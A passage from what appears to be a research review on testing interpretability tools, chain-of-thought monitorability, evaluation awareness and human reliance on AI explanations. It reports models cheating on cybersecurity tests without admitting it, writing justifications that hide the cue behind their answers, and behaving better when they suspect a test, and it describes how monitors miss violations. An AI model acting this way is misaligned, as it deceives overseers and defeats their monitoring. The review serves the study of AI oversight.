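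The same demand applies to the Sonnet 4.5 result. Joshi and colleagues warn that a pattern that changes a model's behaviour may combine several concepts. Subtracting it might therefore have directly caused some misaligned behaviour, as well as revealing some that was hidden. One check would be to subtract unrelated patterns of the same strength and see whether the rate of misaligned behaviour also rises.

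Forward simulation with people has this weakness too. Nine of the best predictors in Baer and colleagues' study named a wrong rule, so their high scores did not rule out a rival account of what they had learned. CHIVE does somewhat better. Its false claims are rival explanations that failed when the investigator tested them, so a tool can't score well by endorsing everything that sounds plausible. But CHIVE includes only rivals that the investigator thought of, and only behaviour whose cause can be isolated by editing the prompt.

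Karvonen and colleagues accept that their task is a proxy. Developers want tools that read activations to answer questions such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed a model's behaviour. Nobody can check the answers to those questions, so Karvonen and colleagues argue that the best option is to test the tools on questions of the same form that have known answers. Success would be a reason to trust a tool more in the cases nobody can check, and failure would be a reason to trust it less. They add that the proxy's usefulness depends on how far the causes it covers overlap with the causes developers care about. They expect some overlap because many CHIVE cases depend on how a model interprets its input, such as an ambiguous sentence.

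This seems a good reason to have the test, but a weaker reason to extend its negative result to hidden motives. CHIVE's causes are mostly visible in the prompt, and a predictor that reads the conversation already scores about 0.8. An unspoken suspicion might leave no trace in the conversation, so a tool that doesn't improve predictions in CHIVE could still improve them when the cause is hidden. To find out, researchers would need cases with hidden causes and known answers, which largely means going back to planting the causes.

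*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the DeepMind post, supports the move to proxy tasks but warns that a proxy may drift further from the real goal the more researchers optimise for it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest training existing tools on CHIVE's data, but a tool trained that way might learn which kinds of edit usually matter without getting better at reading activations. A higher score would therefore need to be confirmed on a different task.

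*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) lists proxy tasks as the main measure for pragmatic research, and faithfulness and simulatability as the measures for research that seeks complete understanding. CHIVE uses simulatability as a proxy task, so it doesn't fit neatly into either category. Its tools may read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor is supposed to foresee. This rule excludes some of the methods that pragmatic researchers value most. The researchers who exposed Sonnet 4.5's behaviour did so by changing its activations, so CHIVE's negative result does not apply to their method.

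## Tests of written reasoning as an aid to monitoring

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. People can read this text, called the reasoning trace, without special tools. AI companies use it to oversee agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by running code and using other software. Usually a second model, the monitor, reads the agent's actions, its trace or both, and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, calls monitoring written reasoning a unique opportunity for AI safety.

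A trace can be useful for monitoring even when it is too incomplete to serve as an explanation. Bob needs the real reasons for his refusal, but a monitor only has to detect a stated behaviour. Suppose an agent at the bank writes "the administrator's password is in this file, so I can skip the approval step". That sentence justifies an alarm even if the trace leaves out nearly everything else the network computed. But even a complete and accurate trace is useless to a monitor that can't follow it.

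*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as monitorable to the extent that it can be caught doing something undesirable. Whether it gets caught depends on the monitor and the behaviour as well as the agent, so a good result with one monitor may not carry over to another.

### Hint experiments

The commonest test of whether traces leave out something important has four steps:

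1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a wrong option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Pick out the cases in which the model switches to C.
4. Check whether the trace mentions the professor.

If the trace argues for C only on its merits, it has probably left out something that changed the answer. Turpin and colleagues found such omissions in 2023. In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). When the researchers rewarded models for following cues to wrong answers, the models often invented justifications for those answers.

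Recent figures are higher. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, added sentences such as "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer" to medical questions. When the small open model Qwen3-8B gave the suggested answer, a monitor judged that the trace had ignored the cue in only 6% of responses. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, used the professor cue and found it mentioned in 73% of traces. But in 21 of the 30 traces behind that figure, the model saw the cue and did not switch its answer, so the figure isn't comparable with the 25% for Claude. The models and cues also differ between the studies, so it's hard to say how much traces have improved.

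Researchers also disagree about what it means when a trace omits the cue. Exame describes work from July 2026 by Zaman and Srivastava, who showed that a cue can influence the written steps without being named. A model might read the professor's opinion, spend its whole trace looking for arguments in favour of C, and then answer C because of those arguments. For some models, more than half of the traces that failed the mention test passed other measures of faithfulness. This is a good objection to calling those traces unfaithful, but it matters less for monitoring, because a monitor meant to catch swayed answers needs some sign of the cue.

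### Legibility and coverage

An approach that takes less work is to check whether traces are legible and complete enough to monitor. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to score each trace from 0 to 4 on legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether the person who asked the question could follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. A trace in a language that person doesn't know can score 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage if a translation would contain every step.

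The researchers scored only correct answers to hard problems. They left out easy problems because the model might work out the answer without its reasoning trace and write a justification afterwards. They left out wrong answers because the trace might be muddled only because the problem was too hard. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, got 97–100% of the available marks for legibility and 95–99% for coverage. To check the scoring model, the researchers scrambled good traces, which lowered its legibility scores to between 0 and 50%, and deleted steps, which lowered its coverage scores.

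With these scores, a developer would probably notice if a new training method was making traces unreadable. The scores are weak evidence that a monitor would catch misconduct. If a cue pointed to the right answer and the model followed it, a trace with a sound derivation would get full marks without mentioning the cue. If a cue led the model to a wrong answer, that answer would not be scored. Emmons and colleagues say that their scores do not measure faithfulness and may overestimate monitorability outside benchmarks.

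Later tests of agents suggest that this caution was justified. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put five leading models through 475 runs of cybersecurity tests each, and that all five cheated. The models often did not reason about the cheating in their traces, and some wrote hardly anything about the step where they cheated. A model may not need written reasoning to look up an answer online, whereas it needs the steps of a mathematical proof, so a trace can cover all of them.

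The range of tasks that need written reasoning is also shrinking. AISI estimated that the hardest problems OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve without written working would take a strong student in mathematics competitions about 40 minutes, compared with at most 6 minutes for earlier models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A benchmark that was hard enough for Emmons and colleagues' purposes in 2025 may therefore be too easy now.

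### Detections and false alarms

Guan and colleagues proposed a more direct measure in 2025, which scores a monitor's verdicts in hint experiments. It has to deal with an awkward problem. When a model gives the suggested answer, nobody can tell whether it would have given the same answer without the cue. But comparing many responses with and without the cue shows the minimum share of suggested answers that the cue must have caused. As Lewis-Lim and colleagues set it out, if the model gives the suggested answer in a fraction *p*₁ of responses with the cue and *p*₀ without it, that minimum share is

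*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) ÷ *p*₁

The monitor should flag at least this share of the suggested answers given with the cue. Its detection rate *D* is the share it does flag divided by *R*, with a maximum of 1. Two other numbers measure how well it avoids false alarms. *N*₀ is the share of responses without the cue that it leaves unflagged, and *N*₁ is the share it leaves unflagged when the model saw the cue but gave a different answer. The score, called g-mean², is

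g-mean² = *D* × √(*N*₀ × *N*₁)

Suppose a model answers C in 10 of 100 responses without the professor cue and 50 of 100 with it. Then *R* = (0.5 − 0.1) ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, so the cue caused at least 40 of the 50 C answers. The monitor flags 30 of those 50, or 0.6, so *D* = 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. It wrongly flags 2 of the 100 responses without the cue (*N*₀ = 0.98) and 14 of the 50 responses with the cue in which the model did not answer C (*N*₁ = 0.72). The score is 0.75 × √(0.98 × 0.72) = 0.63. A monitor that flagged everything or nothing would score 0.

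The formula does not show whether the trace helped the monitor, though. In the same example, a simple rule could flag every response with the answer C. It would catch all 50 suggested answers, raise no false alarms when the model does not follow the cue, and raise 10 when there is no cue. It would score √0.9, or about 0.95, without using any of the reasoning. Evaluators therefore need to compare a monitor's score with the score achievable from the answer alone.

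### Li and colleagues' two case studies

Li and colleagues ran into exactly this problem in one of two studies designed to separate four properties that researchers often treat as one:

- **Reasoning visibility:** an observer can read the trace or some version of it. Companies often release only a summary, which may leave out the hesitation and backtracking that a monitor could use.
- **Mechanistic faithfulness:** the trace reflects the internal computation that produced the answer.
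- **Mechanistic localizability:** researchers can find a small part of the network that controls the behaviour predictably.
- **Behavioural monitorability:** a particular monitor detects a particular behaviour more accurately than a simple baseline does, on cases that nobody used to set it up.

In the security study, the open model DeepSeek-14B searched 200 pieces of code for vulnerabilities. To look for evidence that its traces were faithful, Li and colleagues first trained simple classifiers to tell from the model's activations whether a trace contained a given reasoning step, such as identifying a vulnerability. These classifiers worked well, but so did classifiers given only the text, so the activations might just have reflected that text.

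The researchers then removed the pattern of activation linked to identifying a vulnerability. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed a random pattern. This suggests the vulnerability pattern helps produce the verdict, but the evidence is fairly weak (p = 0.051), and in 23 of the 59 cases at least one verdict was unreadable.

Next, they tested a monitor under generous conditions. The monitor was a panel of three OpenAI models, which saw the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer, and labelled each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. The panel agreed with a human reviewer on 25 of 59 analyses, an accuracy of 0.42. Always guessing "correct", the most common label, would have scored 0.53. The panel also scored below this baseline on analyses by two larger models. Across all three models, it recognised only 4 of 34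 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

In one case, the panel unanimously accepted an incorrect analysis from DeepSeek-14B. According to the analysis, null characters hidden in a string would make a program reserve too little memory and then overflow it. But the functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the first null character, so the copy would fit.

A second human expert with the same information agreed moderately well with the first, so the task was possible. But the sample of 59 cases overrepresents the monitor's errors by design, so 0.42 is not an estimate of its everyday accuracy. The panel did somewhat better at the simpler task of separating fully correct analyses from the rest (0.66, against a baseline of 0.53), although the difference could be due to chance. A panel with models from three companies reached 0.71 in an exploratory test. Li and colleagues accept that stronger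 monitors may well close the gap.

The second study used the professor cue on 398 questions. In 48 cases, DeepSeek-14B answered correctly without the cue and switched to the professor's wrong answer with it. A monitor, GPT-5.4, received the question, the trace, the final answer and the correct answer for 11 of these cases and 11 in which the model had not switched. It classified all 22 correctly, but this does not show that the trace helped. The model gave the professor's answer in every switched case and the correct answer in every other, so a rule based only on the final answer also classified all 22 correctly.

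Li and colleagues also tried to find where in the network the cue had its effect. They copied activations from a run without the cue into a run with it, and checked whether the model moved back towards its original answer. None of the seven versions of this test found a small site that controlled the switch. The mechanism may be spread across the network, or the methods may be too crude. Although the monitor scored perfectly, the researchers could not say how the cue worked or whether the traces described it accurately.

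The faithfulness of the traces remains uncertain in both studies, so they don't clearly show a faithful trace defeating a monitor and an unfaithful one helping it. But the general argument doesn't depend on them. A monitor can fail on a faithful trace because the subject is too difficult for it, and it can succeed with an unfaithful trace that still reveals what the agent is doing. For example, if an agent writes that it is copying customers' files "to make a backup" when it has some other reason, the trace still shows the copying.

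Mistaking one property for the other can waste effort. A developer who blames unfaithful traces for the panel's failure might train the model to write longer ones, when the problem was the judges. Li and colleagues want researchers to list every link that a claim depends on, from computation to trace to output to monitor, and to mark each as supported, unsupported or assumed. Their evidence would support a university using the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases, but not presenting the traces to students as accounts of how the model reached its answers.

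A trace can make a monitor worse. In an AISI simulation that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it saw only the record of actions, and 51% when it also saw the full trace. OpenAI has not published the number of records or explained the drop in detection, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The trace may have offered innocent-sounding reasons for actions that otherwise looked suspicious. In other published tests, traces helped monitors find problems that the actions alone did not reveal. It seems unsafe to assume either result for a new monitor without testing it with and without the trace.

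### Training for shorter reasoning

Long traces are expensive, so developers train models to write less. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured how this affects faithfulness and monitorability. They trained three small open models with three methods that reward brevity in different ways. They measured faithfulness with Normalized Simulatability Gain, which measures how much an explanation helps others predict a model's answers. They measured monitorability with g-mean², using a monitor that saw only the trace.

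Faithfulness fell significantly after training in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the models had become less consistent and so harder to predict. Before training, one model nearly always based its diabetes predictions on a patient's glucose level, and its traces named glucose as the deciding factor. After training, the traces still did so, but the model predicted diabetes for about a quarter of patients with normal glucose.

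Monitorability fell only slightly in most cases. When the cue was information about a user's opinions, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, even with traces up to 70% shorter. On the medical questions, most models lost 0.1 or less, but all three models lost more than 0.2 under the strictest length limit, with Qwen3-4B falling from 0.87 to 0.62.

Scores depended on how far training had shortened a model's traces compared with their original length. One model scored 0.49 even though its traces were longer than those of another model that scored 0.83. Some heavily shortened traces stopped mentioning the cue. For Qwen3-8B, the share that ignored it rose from 6% to 40%. Others mentioned the cue but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion the model had supposedly reached by itself. For Qwen3-4B, the share of responses that did this rose from 11% to 37%.

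These results fit Li and colleagues' argument, since the same training often damaged only one of the two properties. But Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured the properties on different tasks, which may explain some of the contrast. They also did not test agents, because even models of 32 billion parameters could not complete the available agent tests reliably enough.

### Models that suspect a test

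Monitors and behavioural tests are both less useful if models act differently when they think someone is checking. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, warns that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. It found, according to 凤凰网, that models sometimes behave differently when monitored. Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably looked safer in Anthropic's tests than it was, because it recognised that it was being tested.

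A test can also make models look less safe than they are in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six OpenAI models in real use with the same models in a safety test of whether agents respect warnings they come across during a task. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Depending on the model, suspicion of being tested appeared in the traces of 57.0–83.7% of test runs, but only 4.6–23.5% of comparable cases in real use.

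Suspicion alone does not seem to explain the gap. When Hsu and Arnesen told the agents only that they were being evaluated, performance did not change significantly. When they named an objective for the test, performance rose substantially if the objective was correct and fell substantially if it was wrong. In the original test, agents succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, but the experiment with stated objectives does not depend on that match.

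A small experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 found a large effect in the more worrying direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) placed the model in an environment that tempted it to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line barely changed the rate, from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative because it comes from a single environment. It need not conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the added line also gave the model a clue about what the benchmark measured.

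Knowing how often a model suspects a test is not enough to correct its score. Using tools that read the model's internals, Anthropic found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, found little or no estimate in the company's report of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Reasoning traces can't settle the matter either, because a model may recognise a test without saying so in writing. Anthropic accepts that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

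OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) still treats fixed tests as useful for comparing models. Such comparisons work if suspicion of being tested distorts every model's score by about the same amount. But OpenAI also says, as Infobae reports, that each generation detects tests more easily, so an apparent improvement between generations could partly come from a change in how the models interpret the test's purpose. Realistic simulations reduce this problem but don't remove it, because a model can recognize even a replay of a real conversation as a test if the simulated tools return inconsistent results.

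Hint experiments may be distorted in the same way. A professor's opinion placed just before a multiple-choice question looks artificial. If a model treats the question as a likely test, it might discuss the opinion more openly than a similar remark from a real user, so the measured mention rates could be too high. Hsu and Arnesen's approach could be adapted to check this by finding naturally occurring cues in records of real use and measuring how often the traces mention them.

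## Experiments on whether explanations help people rely on the right answers

A bank loan officer who receives a model's recommendations has to notice when they are wrong, much as a monitor has to notice when an AI agent goes wrong.

A good explanation should help a bank employee reviewing applications to rely on a model appropriately, which means following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. If the model is wrong about one application in five, an explanation that persuades her to accept every recommendation will make her wrong just as often, and the bank will gain nothing by employing her. Her trust in the model is a poor guide to whether she relies on it appropriately, because trust is an attitude and reliance is an act. She might distrust the model but follow it because she has fifty files to get through, or trust it but overrule it on a case she knows well.

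### Two rates

In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed a way to measure appropriate reliance, which Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe in a review of such measures. A person makes a decision alone, sees the AI's advice, and then makes a final decision. The measure consists of two rates:

relative AI reliance = (cases where the person starts wrong and switches to right advice) ÷ (all cases where the person starts wrong and the advice is right)

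relative self-reliance = (cases where the person starts right and resists wrong advice) ÷ (all cases where the person starts right and the advice is wrong)

Higher scores are better on both measures. Someone who always follows the advice scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse.

Suppose the officer decides 100 applications. She and the model agree from the start on 60 of them, and both are right about 50 of those. In 20 others she starts wrong and the model is right, and in the last 20 she starts right and the model is wrong. The bank tries two explanations:

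| | Switches to right advice | Resists wrong advice | Final decisions that match the advice | Final decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 10 of 20 (50%) | 15 of 20 (75%) | 75 | 75 |
| Explanation A | 13 of 20 (65%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 81 | 75 |
| Explanation B | 17 of 20 (85%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 81 | 83 |

Both explanations raise her agreement with the model from 75% to 81%, so a bank that measured only agreement would rate them equally. But only explanation B helps her tell good advice from bad. Explanation A makes her more compliant, so she corrects three more of her own mistakes but also accepts three more of the model's.

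Explanations can make people follow a model's advice more often without clearly helping them tell right advice from wrong. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on a model's predictions more when they saw explanations, but much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong, and their accuracy hardly changed. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised appropriate reliance slightly, by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But their effect on how often people followed advice did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against concluding that they helped people tell the two apart. If advice is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more often can raise appropriate reliance overall.

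The two rates leave out the 60 cases where the officer and the model agreed from the start, including the 10 where both were wrong. An explanation might make her reconsider one of these shared mistakes, for example by showing that the model had misread the applicant's income, but neither rate would count that. The method also requires her to decide before she sees the advice, whereas at work the recommendation may already be on the screen when she opens the file.

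### Competing views and novice participants

Researchers do not agree on what appropriate reliance is. In a review, Raees and Papangelis found 22 experiments that measured it by what people did. Ten of these use Schemmer and colleagues' approach. Another ten use what they call the traditional view, which compares the advice with the final decision without considering what the person thought beforehand. Under this view, following wrong advice is over-reliance and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. This is simpler to measure, but over-reliance then includes mistakes the person would have made anyway. If the officer had already decided to refuse a good applicant and the model then recommended refusal, the refusal would count as over-reliance.

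The other two studies take a "dominance" view, from work by Cabitza and colleagues, which focuses on whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the person. It names every combination of first decision, advice and final decision. In this scheme, an officer who corrects her own mistake by following right advice shows "beneficial over-reliance", but the same act counts as a success under the other two views. Readers who compare rates of over-reliance between studies therefore need to check which definition each study used.

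There is also little evidence about professionals. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, mostly online crowd workers, and almost half gave participants tasks unrelated to their expertise. Seven simulated the AI instead of using a real one.

The studies tried various ways to improve reliance. Seven report a positive effect, five a negative one and six no clear effect. The methods that helped mostly made people think harder or gave them a second opinion. The review found that showing similar examples, feature attributions or the model's uncertainty had no effect on appropriate reliance, although only a few studies support each finding. The finding on similar examples matters for the bank because Arya and colleagues suggested similar past applicants as the natural explanation for a loan officer.

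People also seem to weigh the effort of checking advice against the consequences of a mistake. Raees and Papangelis cite work by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people over-relied less when a right answer was worth much more to them than the effort of finding it. If so, results from crowd workers with little at stake may exaggerate how readily a professional would accept bad advice. But an officer with many files waiting also has a reason not to check.

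### Eight exam problems

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from the advanced entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants knew the basics of these subjects but mostly could not solve the problems. The researchers wanted people who could not easily check the answers themselves, because someone who can work out the answer does not need an explanation to judge it.

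Each participant saw eight problems with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, half of them right and half wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the rest at random. For each one, the participant said whether the AI's answer was right, earning 25 cents for every correct judgment on top of a base payment of $3. The study had five groups of 25 people, who saw one of the following:

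- the answer alone
- the answer with DeepSeek R1's full reasoning trace
- the answer with a short summary of the trace, written by another model
- the answer with an argument that it was right, from a model instructed to defend it
- the answer with arguments for and against it, also written afterwards by a model

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgments | False trust rate |
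|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

The false trust rate is the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

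The false trust rate, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, is highest for people who saw no explanation. It is lower for people who saw reasoning traces only because they accepted more right answers. People accepted about 54% of wrong answers whether or not they saw a trace. Given 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, people who see only the answers would accept about 60 of the right ones and 54 of the wrong ones, so their false trust rate would be 54 ÷ 114, or 47%. People who also see traces would accept 75 of the right ones and 54 of the wrong ones, so theirs would be 54 ÷ 129, or 42%.

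The best type of explanation depends on the measure. People accepted the fewest wrong answers when shown arguments for and against, and the most right answers when shown traces. The two types tied on correct judgments.

The paper's abstract describes traces less favorably than these results justify. It states that traces and after-the-fact explanations make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. That roughly fits the argument for the answer, which raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong ones by 4, but not traces, which raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The abstract also claims that arguments for and against were the only format that really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Yet traces produced just as many correct judgments, and even the summaries made people accept more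 right answers and fewer wrong ones. The introduction states that traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust compared with no explanation, but in the table every explanation reduced it.

These differences are too uncertain to justify redesigning a chatbot. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% amounts to about seven judgments. The margin of error on that difference would be about 14 points either way even if all the judgments were independent, and judgments by the same person are not. The increase in accepted right answers with traces is larger, but only just large enough to distinguish from chance.

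The ranking also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Palod and colleagues made half the answers wrong so that accepting answers carelessly would lead to many mistakes. If 90% of the answers were right and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, they would judge 72% of answers correctly with traces and 66% with arguments for and against. Accepting every answer would give 90%. Compared with traces, the two-sided arguments would prevent less than one acceptance of a wrong answer per 100 answers, but would make people reject six to seven more right ones. That would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did at least about nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which might be true in medicine but probably isn't for homework.

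The results also depended on how much people said they knew. On problems they said they could not solve, they judged 46.7% of answers correctly without an explanation, 56.7% with arguments for and against, and 58.9% with traces. On problems they said they knew, the group that saw no explanation did best, at 80.0%, although these subgroups are small. People's impressions of the explanations were misleading. They said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the trace. But a separate model had written that argument afterwards, and it led people to accept the largest number of wrong answers.

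### The most an explanation could add

If an explanation doesn't improve people's decisions, the explanation may be bad, or the decisions may have had little room for improvement. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) offers a way to distinguish these cases before anyone tests the explanation on people.

Their method starts from a specific decision. A person chooses an action *a* without knowing some fact *s*, such as whether an applicant will repay, and a scoring rule *u*(*a*, *s*) gives the value of each possible result. The method then imagines an ideal decision-maker who knows all the relevant statistics, and calculates that decision-maker's average score (E means average) with different amounts of information:

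*R*₀ = max over *a* of E[ *u*(*a*, *s*) ]

*R*(*X*) = E[ max over *a* of E[ *u*(*a*, *s*) given *x* ] ]

*R*₀ is the best average score from taking the same action every time. *R*(*X*) is the best average score from choosing an action for each case using everything in its file *x*. The difference, *R*(*X*) − *R*₀, is the most that using the files can add to the average score.

People already use some of that information, so the method also needs their decisions without the explanation, written *H*. *R*(*H*) is the best average score the ideal decision-maker could get by seeing only those decisions. The most that an explanation could add is then

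room for improvement = *R*(*X*) − *R*(*H*)

This is the best possible score using all the available information, minus the best possible score using only the information that people's own decisions already reflect.

Suppose the bank gives one point for each right decision. If 60% of applicants would repay, lending to everyone scores an average of 0.60. Perfect use of the files would score 0.85, a gain of 0.25. The officer, who sees the model's recommendations but no explanations, scores 0.75, and nobody who knew only her decisions could do better. An explanation can therefore add at most 0.10. If it raises her score to 0.77, it has achieved a fifth of the possible gain. If she already scored 0.84, even a perfect explanation could add only 0.01 and would look useless in an experiment.

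The method has a consequence that seems odd at first. An ideal decision-maker would gain nothing from an explanation that a computer derives from the file and the model's prediction, because everything in it was already there. Such explanations can help only because people fail to use all the information they have. The total value of the files is therefore the same for every explanation. To compare explanations, Guo and colleagues calculate how much an explanation *Z* would add by itself to what people's decisions already contain:

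value of *Z* beyond people's decisions = *R*(*H* and *Z*) − *R*(*H*)

The first step needs only past cases with known outcomes. The other steps need a pilot study in which people decide without explanations. If the officer also knows things not in the file, such as how an applicant answered her questions, the evaluator can add her decisions to the file and check whether the best possible score rises.

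Guo and colleagues applied this to two earlier experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of the available value, leaving a lot of room for improvement. Heat maps of important words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. In the other experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. Nearly all the explanations contained almost nothing useful beyond what people's decisions already reflected, and the changes in accuracy ranged from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 1.

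In the hotel experiment, heat maps that highlighted words at random raised accuracy by 7 points (95% confidence interval 3 to 10), compared with 10 points (7 to 13) for real heat maps. Much of the benefit therefore seems not to have depended on highlighting the right words. The heat maps may have made people read more carefully or follow the system more often. Researchers who compared real heat maps only with no explanation would have attributed the whole 10 points to the heat maps' content.

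Guo and colleagues argue that their method would have predicted the failure in the second experiment. This is plausible, but they made the calculation after the result was known, and there were only two experiments. Publishing the predictions first would be a fairer test. Still, the idea helps make sense of other findings. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* found that lay readers of radiology reports were more likely to make decisions that matched experts' answers when they saw explanations, and lay readers presumably have more to gain than radiologists. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, an ideal reasoner could have solved every problem, so the highest possible score was 100%. The best explanations raised correct judgments from 54% to 60%, a small part of the possible gain.

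An explanation can also contain the right information without people using it. Guo and colleagues ran a small version of a model audit, in which the task was to tell whether someone had trained a model on toxic comments. Three features from a sparse autoencoder contained nearly all the information needed. But a language model standing in for the human auditor gained only 2 percentage points in accuracy from three features and 4 from five. Similarly, investigators in AuditBench often had good evidence but failed to use it.

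The method only works if someone can eventually observe the outcomes. A bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its repayment records cover only the applicants it accepted. The method also needs a scoring rule, and the choice of rule can change which explanation is worth more. In Guo and colleagues' medical example, a biopsy that finds disease scores 1, a needless biopsy scores 0, and no biopsy scores 0.5. A hospital that thought a missed cancer was much worse than a needless biopsy would need different scores, which might change the result.

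### Clinicians with a second opinion

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations on 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed ten photographs that showed either malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. They were given a model's diagnosis as a second opinion, based on its scores for clinical concepts such as "plaque" and "scale". The clinicians could see these scores and change them with sliders, which updated the model's diagnosis. Some also saw saliency maps.

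The model was 88% accurate on its full test set but only 70% accurate on the ten photographs, so the clinicians had good reason to overrule it sometimes. Seven of the 12 used the sliders, making 93 changes in total. They made some changes to correct concepts the model seemed to have got wrong, and others to see how the diagnosis would respond.

The researchers ran a second experiment in which 104 lay people played blackjack with a model's advice. They conclude from both experiments that explanations increased people's agreement with the model but did not significantly improve their accuracy, and that people's trust was sometimes misplaced. This pattern matches explanation A. However, only the blackjack experiment had a group without explanations, so the clinicians' results show how specialists used the explanations, but not whether they would have made better or worse diagnoses without them.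 Even with such a group, 12 clinicians would have been too few to detect anything but a large effect.

Expertise may protect people from wrong AI advice less than one would hope. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* cites research in which experts thought less of an AI's advice but made about as many errors as non-experts when the advice was wrong. It also cites studies in which explanations did not solve this problem and sometimes made people worse at noticing mistakes.

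Larger reviews of medical studies report mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* identified 13 studies of whether explanations improved clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found that performance was worse than with unexplained AI. A review of medical imaging, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found positive effects on diagnosis in a larger share of studies, 23 of 34.

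The difference may come partly from what the studies compared. Those in the imaging review mostly measured performance before and after clinicians received help, or how well clinicians and the AI agreed. In one, the accuracy of neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included explanations. The AI's diagnosis could account for the entire increase, even without the explanations. Counting positive studies also ignores the size of the effects. Another study counts as positive even though examples raised accuracy only from 78.8% to 80.9%.

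### Averages over many experiments

A meta-analysis combines effect sizes instead of counting positive results. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is the most useful one here because it separates the value of explanations from the value of AI advice. It covers 33 studies from 27 articles, all of which measured how often people chose correctly between two options. It excludes studies that asked people to predict a model's output, such as forward-simulation studies.

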